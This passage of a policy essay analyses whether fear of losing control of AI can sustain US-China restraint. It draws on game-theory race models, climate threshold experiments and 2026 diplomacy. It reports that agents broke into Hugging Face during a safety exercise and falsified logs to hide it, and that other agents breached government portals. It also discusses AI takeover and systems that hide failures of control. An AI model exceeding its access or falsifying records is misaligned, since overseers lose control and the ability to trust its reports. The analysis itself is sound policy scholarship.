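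In one version, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In each of the others, they knew only a range, centred on 150, from which a computerised spinning wheel would pick the threshold after they had contributed. Before contributing, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

In every version, players would earn much more if the group cooperated. With a threshold of 150, each player would leave with €32.50 if the group shared the burden equally, compared with €16 if nobody contributed. Even with a range of 100 to 200, each player would leave with €30 if the group contributed 200 chips.

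But each player also had a reason to let others pay. An expensive chip cost its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, which was worth 15/R euros to the buyer. Buying it was therefore worthwhile only if R was below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate when R was below this dividing line and fail when it was above.

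| Threshold | Value to the buyer of the risk removed by one chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 with certainty, the other 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | None, though one reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

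The results match the prediction closely. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 took groups from partial success to complete failure. Players mostly pledged what they meant to give when uncertainty was low, but when it was high, they pledged mainly to encourage others to contribute.

In AI, the equivalent of the threshold is the level of capability beyond which developers lose control. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be at any of R steps in capability, and that crossing it would cause a state a loss of X. One more step brings the state a gain of g and adds a 1/R chance of catastrophe, so it is worth taking if g is greater than X/R. If R is large enough, every step looks worthwhile even though the whole sequence is likely to end in disaster. On this reasoning, two governments can reach a deal without knowing how bad a loss of control would be, but may struggle if they don't know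 how far they can safely go.

The same formula also gives a reason for optimism, because cooperation is easier to sustain when players have more to lose. If the players had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the dividing line would have moved from 15.8 to about 105, and even the widest range would have been narrow enough to make cooperation stable. A government that thinks AI could kill everyone has far more at stake, relative to what it would give up by holding back, than a student with €15 to lose. But a government that expects AI to give it lasting dominance also has far more to gain from the next step. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

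#### Whether students can stand in for states

Students playing once for about €30 are very different from the governments of the United States and China. The ten players were anonymous and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. Two governments that have dealt with each other for decades can watch each other, retaliate and try again if talks fail, which should make cooperation easier. However, the players could rely on everyone receiving the same payoffs and trust the experimenters to count the chips, while rival states have no such referee.

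The experiment is more useful as a test of the theory than as a forecast of what governments will do. The theory predicted a sharp change in behavior at a particular point, and participants with their own money at stake behaved that way. The climate record also fits the theory, since greenhouse gas concentrations kept rising after governments adopted a 2-degree goal in the Copenhagen Accord. But climate policy has failed for many reasons, including the cost of replacing fossil fuels, so this is weak evidence that threshold uncertainty was responsible.

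Some research has studied actual policymakers. In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, researchers showed them the predictions of different climate models and asked how likely they thought various temperature rises were. This method can show how officials form beliefs about an uncertain danger, but not whether they would keep an agreement that required sacrifices.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold. A vague fear of losing control should therefore help an AI agreement more than no fear, even if it helps much less than a precise one.

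Nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, either. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) studied groups that didn't know how long they had to avoid a tipping point. This uncertainty made players respond more to one another's contributions, which could help rivals who move in small matching steps, but it also made behaviour more polarised.

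### What rivals know about each other

States may also be unsure how capable their rivals are, and the formal models suggest that this uncertainty can make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

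A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. When μ is large, skill decides most races and cutting corners adds little. For two teams that consider each other's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
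| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 42% | 23% |

Public knowledge of capabilities can make a race riskier. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind, however capable both are, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams. Less hostility can reverse this result. With hostility (e) at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is about 56 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent when capabilities are public.

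The model does not show that ignorance about control is safer as well, because every team in it knows exactly how much risk its precautions remove. A real team might think its precautions gave it a 90 per cent chance of success when the true figure was 50 per cent, and it would then take more risk than it intended.

The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption in a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its precautions, the first state wins with probability

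exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, and a 73 per cent chance if m is 10. As m rises without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning. Decisiveness, measured by m, also determines whether openness makes a race safer. In one high-enmity case, public information about capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Openness shows a state that is far behind that sacrificing safety is pointless, but it also shows two evenly matched states that a small sacrifice could win the race.

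Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would improve the chance of success. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the American government spent heavily to speed up the work. It went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

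They also discuss the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories made missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When Washington learned in 1961 that the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles, the United States had already built 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. This seems to show the danger of false beliefs more than of secrecy itself. Neither case tests the model, since both were included to illustrate it. But the missile race is a useful warning about AI, because a government that exaggerates its progress to discourage a rival may instead persuade it to hurry.

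The model assumes that the states share a view of how decisive the race is and that they can't make agreements, which limits what it implies for a treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest relaxing both assumptions. A state that believes its rival considers the race decisive might cut corners even if it doesn't think so itself. That could easily happen with AI, since people disagree widely about whether a lead of a few months would matter.

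*The IAEA Solution* describes a model that does allow a deal. The state that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. The two states therefore need some idea of how large the gap is, but that same information can make an uncontrolled race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy, which may make a race safer, also gets in the way of building trust.

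Inspectors would face this problem. If they reported that American and Chinese developers were almost level, the news could reassure both governments while a treaty held. If the treaty then collapsed, both would know that sacrificing a little safety might be enough to win.

### What better evidence would do

A vague fear may be enough to get governments to talk but not to accept limits that require a large sacrifice. When the threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's game could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, most players gave either nothing or ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. Only two of the 100 players gave all 20. Governments might similarly agree to a hotline, an exchange of safety research or a joint statement, which require them to give up little. Delaying a country's most valuable AI systems would be a much larger sacrifice, and a government that can't tell how much the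 delay would reduce the danger is strongly tempted to leave it to its rival.

Better evidence could make burdensome limits easier to accept, but it could also make them impossible to agree on. The two governments in the earlier example think the risk from rushing is equally likely to be 5 or 95 per cent. A finding of 95 per cent would make a deal much easier, while a finding of 5 per cent would turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma. By their own estimates, then, they have an even chance of losing the deal if they wait for the evidence, which is the main argument for negotiating early. But each government also knows it may regret an early promise, so it has a reason to insist on an easy way out.

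Evidence about where control fails would have a more mixed effect. Suppose tests showed that developers could control systems up to a certain level of capability but not beyond it. A state could then see that crossing that line would be disastrous, much like a player who knew that the threshold was 150 chips. It would also learn that it could race safely up to the line. The tests would therefore strengthen the case for a ban above the line but weaken the case for restraint below it.

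Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signs of a climate tipping point may be missing or misleading, or may come too late to do much. Likewise, an AI company's first failure of control might occur in a system capable enough to hide it.

The two governments may also see different evidence. If American researchers found a method of control that worked, Washington could become confident while Beijing remained afraid, and the two would then disagree about a risk that had been uncertain to both. Washington would have a reason to keep the method secret if it wanted Beijing to keep holding back. Knowing this, Beijing might distrust any American claim that AI was still too dangerous to build.

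Governments that disagree about the risk of losing control might still accept a conditional agreement, with limits that apply only if a system fails certain tests of control. A government confident of keeping control would expect to pass the tests and so to give up little by agreeing, while one that feared losing control would expect failures and value the protection. Both would have to accept the tests beforehand, however, and passing them would not prove that a system was safe.

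The agreement would also need penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg describe the catastrophe beyond a known tipping point as a punishment imposed by nature, which deters countries without help from a treaty. When nobody knows where the tipping point is, countries have to create a deterrent themselves, as they did with the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

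## Whether governments act as if control is in doubt

Governments would agree to such penalties only if they took the danger seriously. The timing argument's first premise is that the US and Chinese governments both do. Officials in both countries talk about keeping people in charge of AI, but what the two governments have been willing to give up is better evidence of what they believe.

Even that evidence is imperfect, because a racing country may not fear losing control of AI, or may fear it but distrust its rival too much to hold back. The difference should show in how it treats the possibility of a deal, because a government that is afraid has much more reason to look for ways to trust its rival.

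### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese leaders reached some understanding about AI at each of four meetings between late 2024 and November 2026. None of them limits how capable an AI system either country may build, or how quickly.

| Meeting | What they agreed | Where the agreement appears |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The White House's account of the meeting |
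| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will start a dialogue on AI | Chinese and press accounts, but not the White House's fact sheet |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue will continue, and the governments will set up a channel for AI incidents | Matching statements from both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans will be involved in military decisions | An interview with the US Treasury Secretary |

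The Lima statement by President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping limits how AI is used, but it was easy to accept because neither leader had shown any wish to let a machine decide on nuclear war. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, automating that decision might appeal more to weaker states that are losing ground, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so Beijing may have given up slightly more by making the promise. Neither leader needed to believe that AI might escape human control altogether, since the possibility that a machine would misread a radar signal was enough reason to agree.

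Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, and renewed poultry sales, but does not mention AI. Officials wrote it to advertise trade deals, so the omission proves little about what they feared.

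The talks began in September, with a first session held during trade consultations in New York and Washington. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described them in advance as the first on AI under the Trump administration. China's commerce ministry, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, says the dialogue is part of those consultations and is led by the same two officials, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This gives the AI talks negotiators who have the presidents' attention, but it also means trade disputes could disrupt them. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that the two countries had extended their trade truce by only two months past 10 November.

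The American and Chinese governments published nearly identical statements after the September summit, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange by or in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The American statement calls the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese one calls it AI. Trump dislikes the term "AI", and his administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the dialogue's name doesn't show that the two governments are discussing machines far more capable than people. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

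The White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was equally unclear what notice each side would give the other. Officials still had to settle the details of the channel when the leaders met again two months later, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

Bessent had hoped for more from November. In a speech on the 10th, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). The Chinese commerce ministry had promised the next session of the dialogue by the end of the month. It is unclear whether that session took place. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, and The Straits Times'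 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* describe the outcome of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, but neither mentions a separate session.

### An understanding with no text

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The two leaders did publish a text with Vladimir Putin reaffirming that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That formula dates from the 1980s, so it needed little negotiation.

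Without a text, it is hard to tell how much the military understanding covers. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later of launching a "major military operation". The broadest reading would require a person to approve every shot a drone fires, while the narrowest would let a general order an attack and leave the machines to choose the targets. The narrow reading fits American plans better. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, notes that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that more than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

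Even the broad reading would only stop commanders from handing decisions to machines, and wouldn't help anyone stop an AI that had escaped from its developers. It might also achieve little on the battlefield. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve some decisions for people. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a recommendation takes part in the decision but has little control over it. Liao added that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, which makes it hard to choose which decisions a rule should cover.

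### The agent incidents of 2026

The September talks followed a series of incidents that had made loss of control easier to imagine. These involved AI agents, which carry out tasks online with little human intervention. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions, according to a Reuters report summarised by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Veja adds that OpenAI's agents also got into several American government sites, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed.

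These incidents meet half of the definition of loss of control. The agents acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them, but neither account describes agents that nobody could stop.

They did give diplomats something specific to discuss. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use the new channel would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said future talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. But the Hugging Face attack can't explain why the governments decided to talk, because Trump and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue two months earlier. At most, it helps explain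 why they added a channel for incidents.

The incidents are also easy to see as security failures at American companies, which those companies could fix with better confinement. No Chinese laboratory appears in these accounts, so Beijing could conclude that it had reason to worry about American AI but not to slow its own. Bessent drew almost the opposite lesson. According to Frudd, he told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He seems to have meant deliberate cyberattacks rather than runaway agents. But if the main danger comes from a rival's AI, the obvious response is to get further ahead of that rival.

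The Australian case is harder to dismiss as one country's problem, because Australia could not have fixed the security of an American laboratory, and an agent that breaks into foreign computers makes one country's mistake dangerous for others. Every government therefore has a reason to care about safety elsewhere. But the timing argument requires governments to have a reason to limit their own development, and the case gives them much less reason to do that.

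### Fear or crisis management

Two governments might set up a channel like this simply to avoid a war that neither wants. If an American agent shut down a Chinese hospital by accident, Beijing might mistake it for an attack, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, gave VOA a similar example of what the channel might cover. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said that both countries' leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

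The usual comparison is with the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on building missiles. Fear of a misunderstanding was enough reason to set up the hotline, whether or not either government doubted that it could control its own weapons.

The AI channel also has practical problems that the hotline did not. Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods if it protected sensitive information. A government that warns its rival about an escaped agent also reveals something about the agent, and perhaps about the weakness that let it escape.

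The talks are only weak evidence that the two governments seriously fear losing control, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone initially puts the probability of serious fear at 50 per cent. If frightened governments would set up a dialogue and a hotline 90 per cent of the time, and merely prudent ones 70 per cent of the time, then the existence of both raises that probability to about 56 per cent.

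The lack of limits on development is evidence against serious fear, but it is weak evidence too, because frightened governments that distrust each other often fail to reach a deal. If frightened governments had a 20 per cent chance of agreeing on limits by now, and unafraid governments a 1 per cent chance, the talks and the lack of limits together would leave the probability of serious fear at about 51 per cent. These percentages are only illustrative, but the result is similar whenever both kinds of government would probably talk and probably fail to agree on limits.

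After the September summit, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that its results might already be close to the most that the U.S.-China relationship could accommodate, VOA reported. That would explain the modest results regardless of how afraid either government is. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. The Shenzhen meeting added an unwritten understanding, which does little to contradict his view. McGuire still thought that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. If he is right, better relations might do more for an agreement than more alarming evidence about AI would.

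Crisis management would be a weaker explanation for the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected. A government that feared any escaped AI would want its rival's tests to be good, while one that only wanted to win would have little reason to help its rival avoid mistakes. But a government could share testing methods, which give away little, while withholding anything that would help its rival catch up.

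### How Washington treats the option of restraint

Because the talks are ambiguous, statements about limits may be better evidence of American beliefs. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow rules that stifled the technology, according to VOA. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch. Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents* quoted him as writing before the September meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported that he had asked American companies not to slow down and had consistently dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

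Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A government that raced only because it distrusted China would want to keep a binding deal possible. Kratsios and Trump have not strictly ruled one out, since two countries could agree on limits without a global body, but they have made one harder to propose.

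Trump's position is not entirely consistent. Frudd reported that after Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would put some joint guardrails in place. But he would not accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so anyone who saw a 10 per cent chance of losing all of it for good would think it worth paying a few trillion to remove that chance. Either Trump thinks the danger is much smaller than that, or he doubts that regulation would reduce it. In both cases, the earlier models predict that he would refuse costly restraint.

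Bessent takes the danger more seriously, but he treats it as separate from the race. CNBC asked him how the United States could work with China to limit military AI while also trying to win. He replied that these were two very different matters, that the United States "must stay ahead", and that keeping a human involved in military operations had nothing to do with competition. The timing argument depends on fear of losing control changing how hard each side competes, but Bessent defended the understanding by saying that it did not affect the competition.

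American policy that month fitted his description. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Chip controls slow a rival down, which a government might want because it fears unsafe Chinese AI or simply wants to win. A state that imposes them gives up only some sales and does not have to slow its own laboratories. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the restrictions, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

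Some Americans outside the administration do act as if control were in doubt. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two less ambitious bills to protect human judgement in military uses of AI, but Congress had not passed them by late November. The people who most firmly believe the first premise do not currently negotiate with China.

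### What Beijing means by human control

Xi's public statements fit the premise better than Trump's. In Shenzhen he called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, much as he had in Shanghai in July. He made the same point at the White House in September, but also said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI's development under control, as quoted in Arab News. That statement does not obviously express doubt about control, though a head of state on a formal visit would probably sound confident in any case.

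Chinese officials also worry about what people might do with AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of the September talks says the two countries can jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Both words describe people using AI badly rather than losing control of it. If Beijing mainly fears misuse, its interest in limits doesn't depend on whether engineers can make AI obey.

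China also has reasons other than fear to call for limits on AI. A country that is behind usually gains from rules that slow the leader. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, repeated after the September summit that China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak reported. China would probably have more influence there than in a system built by American companies and their government. Xi's concern may still be sincere, but with these incentives his speeches would sound much the same if it were not.

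Chinese commentators are similarly suspicious of American concern. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. Each government can thus take the other's talk of safety for a competitive move, even if both sincerely fear losing control.

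### Whether China is racing

American officials often justify speed by saying that China is racing, but it is disputed whether China is trying to build superintelligence at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race toward it, and urges the United States to avoid provoking a race. Evidence of American intent to race is easier to find. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

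McGuire's account of a China that thinks it can catch up suggests the opposite, as does Liao's account of an army in a hurry to use AI. But a country can want a strong AI industry and faster military decisions without trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "race" for all of these aims.

Chip purchases are a more concrete clue. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own chips. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. A government determined to build superintelligence as soon as possible would probably buy every good chip it could get. Beijing seems to prefer independence in chips later to more computing power now, which suggests a long competition rather than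 a short one. The evidence is not conclusive, because Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips abroad, a practice Washington considered important enough to restrict.

A state that fears losing control of AI has less reason to race if its rival is holding back. If China is not racing, American officials may be wrong about the main reason they give for refusing restraint. They might reply that China is slow only because it lacks chips and will speed up once it has them. If so, its present pace is little evidence of what it would do under an agreement.

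If China isn't trying to build superintelligence, it would also have less to offer. It could sincerely fear that an American system will escape control, and want the United States to slow down, but it would have no comparable project to halt in return. It could still promise not to start one, and Washington would have to decide how much that promise was worth.

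## Whether reliable alignment would end the common interest

According to the timing argument's third premise, if the United States and China both held back because they feared losing control of AI, reliable alignment would remove their reason for holding back. It would make a race less likely to end in catastrophe, winning more valuable, and AI easier to trust with weapons.

### What changes when AI obeys

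In the worked example of two rival countries, the stag hunt became a prisoner's dilemma when the risk that rushing would cause extinction was cut to 5 per cent. That calculation kept the value of victory the same, but alignment would probably raise it. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that the techniques that align AI also make its behaviour predictable and useful, so nobody could reliably carry out a long plan using an AI they couldn't direct.

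A country might think that rushing alone carries a 30 per cent risk of extinction, and that its AI would be too erratic to deliver more than 70 per cent of the benefits of dominance. Rushing alone is worth 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49 on the earlier scale, while mutual restraint is worth 0.54. If engineers make the AI dependable in everyday use without reducing the risk of extinction, rushing alone becomes worth 0.70 and restraint is no longer stable. This could happen because partial alignment might do little to prevent an AI takeover while making the AI much more useful to its operators.

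Stafford, Trager and Dafoe wrote in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that major military powers had not fielded fully autonomous robotic weapons because they feared killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. Partial progress on safety could persuade those governments that such weapons were safe enough while the danger was still large. Similarly, if software became more reliable, a government might depend on it to detect a nuclear attack and choose a response.

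### How safety research can increase the danger

Stafford and colleagues study this problem with a model of two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state's knowledge rises by chance through three levels. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it reaches the second level, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

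A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's utility by e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the two states. Both states would therefore rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

In this model, safety research makes the powerful version less dangerous to use, but it also makes states more willing to use it. This second effect, called risk compensation, can outweigh the first.

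The size of the effect is easiest to see when both states are at the second level. In the values that Stafford and colleagues use for their charts, the weaker version has a 45 per cent chance of winning, a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise does nothing. The powerful version does nothing only 5 per cent of the time. Each state has a 25 per cent chance of reaching the third level after each period. Solving the model with these values gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster:

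| Chance that the powerful version causes a disaster when used | Overall risk, low enmity (e = 0.3) | Overall risk, high enmity (e = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 31.5% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

When the powerful version is very dangerous, both states use the weaker one. States with low enmity switch to the powerful version once its risk falls to about 21 per cent. Research that cuts the risk from 30 to 20 per cent therefore more than doubles the overall chance of disaster. The states become safer than before the switch only if further research brings the powerful version's risk below about 8 per cent.

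States with high enmity switch to the powerful version once its risk falls to about 34 per cent. At a risk of 30 per cent they are already using it, so any further improvement makes them safer. Marginal safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between rivals who are only moderately hostile, because they are still holding back and a small improvement can lead them to switch. But higher enmity never reduces the overall risk in the model and often increases it.

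This result makes the timing problem worse, because rivals may stop holding back well before alignment is reliable and for a time use systems that are still quite likely to cause a disaster. If researchers went straight from a 30 per cent risk to none, there would be no such period. Stafford and colleagues also found that overall danger rose before it fell as the technology became safer, even when the third level carried some risk.

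The model comes from a preliminary draft and includes no agreements, so states hold back only when doing so is in their own interest. A treaty with penalties might prevent the switch. However, where the model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues report the least risky one, and real rivals might fail to coordinate on it. How closely real governments would follow this pattern is unknown, but the mechanism requires only that they take more risks when the risks seem smaller.

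### Dangers that obedience does not remove

Two rival countries might still have reasons to cooperate after they stop fearing that they will lose control of their own AI. Katzke and Futerman count war and concentrated power as dangers separate from loss of control. Terrorists could also use obedient AI against either country.

#### War

Katzke and Futerman think a country about to lose the race might launch a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using cyber operations or conventional weapons, hoping the rival would not respond with a full nuclear strike. In their view, a state can race without serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would do, don't know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves. Alignment changes none of these conditions, and it might even frighten a rival more, since an obedient superintelligence would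 serve its owner's aims.

The danger of war would have to be large to sustain restraint by itself. With the lower risks in the worked example, rushing alone is worth 0.95 and mutual restraint 0.594. If rushing also carried a chance w of a war as bad as extinction, it would be worth 0.95(1 − w). Restraint would be stable only if that were less than 0.594, so w would have to exceed about 37 per cent. If the country valued a shared order at 0.8 instead of 0.6, a 17 per cent chance of war would be enough.

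*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and his co-authors, gives some reasons to expect a lower risk of attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. They would be more likely to attack if they could see the other side's AI rapidly improving itself.

Fear of war also leads to some kinds of agreement more readily than others. The United States and the Soviet Union never stopped competing because of it, but in 1990 they issued a joint statement favouring nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, so that neither side would gain by striking first. Rivals with obedient AI might similarly agree not to use it against each other's nuclear forces, while still developing it as fast as they could.

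#### Terrorist use

Neither Washington nor Beijing would want terrorists to have an AI that could help them make biological weapons. Alignment strengthens this common interest, because an AI that follows instructions is more useful to a terrorist. *Misalignment or misuse?* also points out that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can reverse its safety training. The two rivals could therefore agree to keep the most capable models away from everyone else even if neither feared losing control of its own.

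This is perhaps the best objection to the third premise, but it supports only some kinds of limits. An agreement to keep AI from terrorists leaves the two governments free to use AI against each other. They might even find such an agreement attractive because it would protect their lead over the rest of the world. So after alignment the two governments may still be able to negotiate limits on the spread of AI, but they would still find it difficult to agree on limits on what they do.

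#### Concentrated power

Katzke and Futerman think a successful project would be especially dangerous to democracy if the government developed the AI quickly and in secret, without public input. Citizens and legislators would have good reason to oppose such a project no matter how well the AI obeyed.

But people who fear concentrated power would mostly want domestic checks. They could demand that courts, legislators and several agencies share control of the AI, whatever China did. The danger becomes a reason for an international agreement mainly when a government resists such checks by saying it has to keep up with its rival. An agreement could also make the problem worse. Carlsmith worries that many forms of international restraint would centralise AI development, because somebody has to decide who may build what and stop everyone else. They could reasonably oppose a treaty that put all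 advanced AI in one international project.

#### Gradual loss of influence

People could lose control even without a rebellious AI. According to *Misalignment or misuse?*, competition could lead them to hand more and more decisions to AI until human wishes had little effect on how society worked. Each step might look sensible. For example, an army that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't, so both stop waiting.

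Even if AI were reliably aligned, both countries would be better off if they agreed to stop handing decisions over to it, so they would still have a common interest. But they may not notice the danger in time, because at each step the AI does what somebody asked it to do. A government that would negotiate after a laboratory accident might never feel the same urgency about a slow transfer of decisions.

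### No single date closes the window

Alignment comes in degrees, although the timing argument can make it sound like a single discovery after which AI is safe. *Misalignment or misuse?* distinguishes two kinds of alignment, which would affect a government's confidence quite differently. An AI is statically aligned if its goals match its operator's now, and dynamically aligned if they will continue to match when the operator's goals change.

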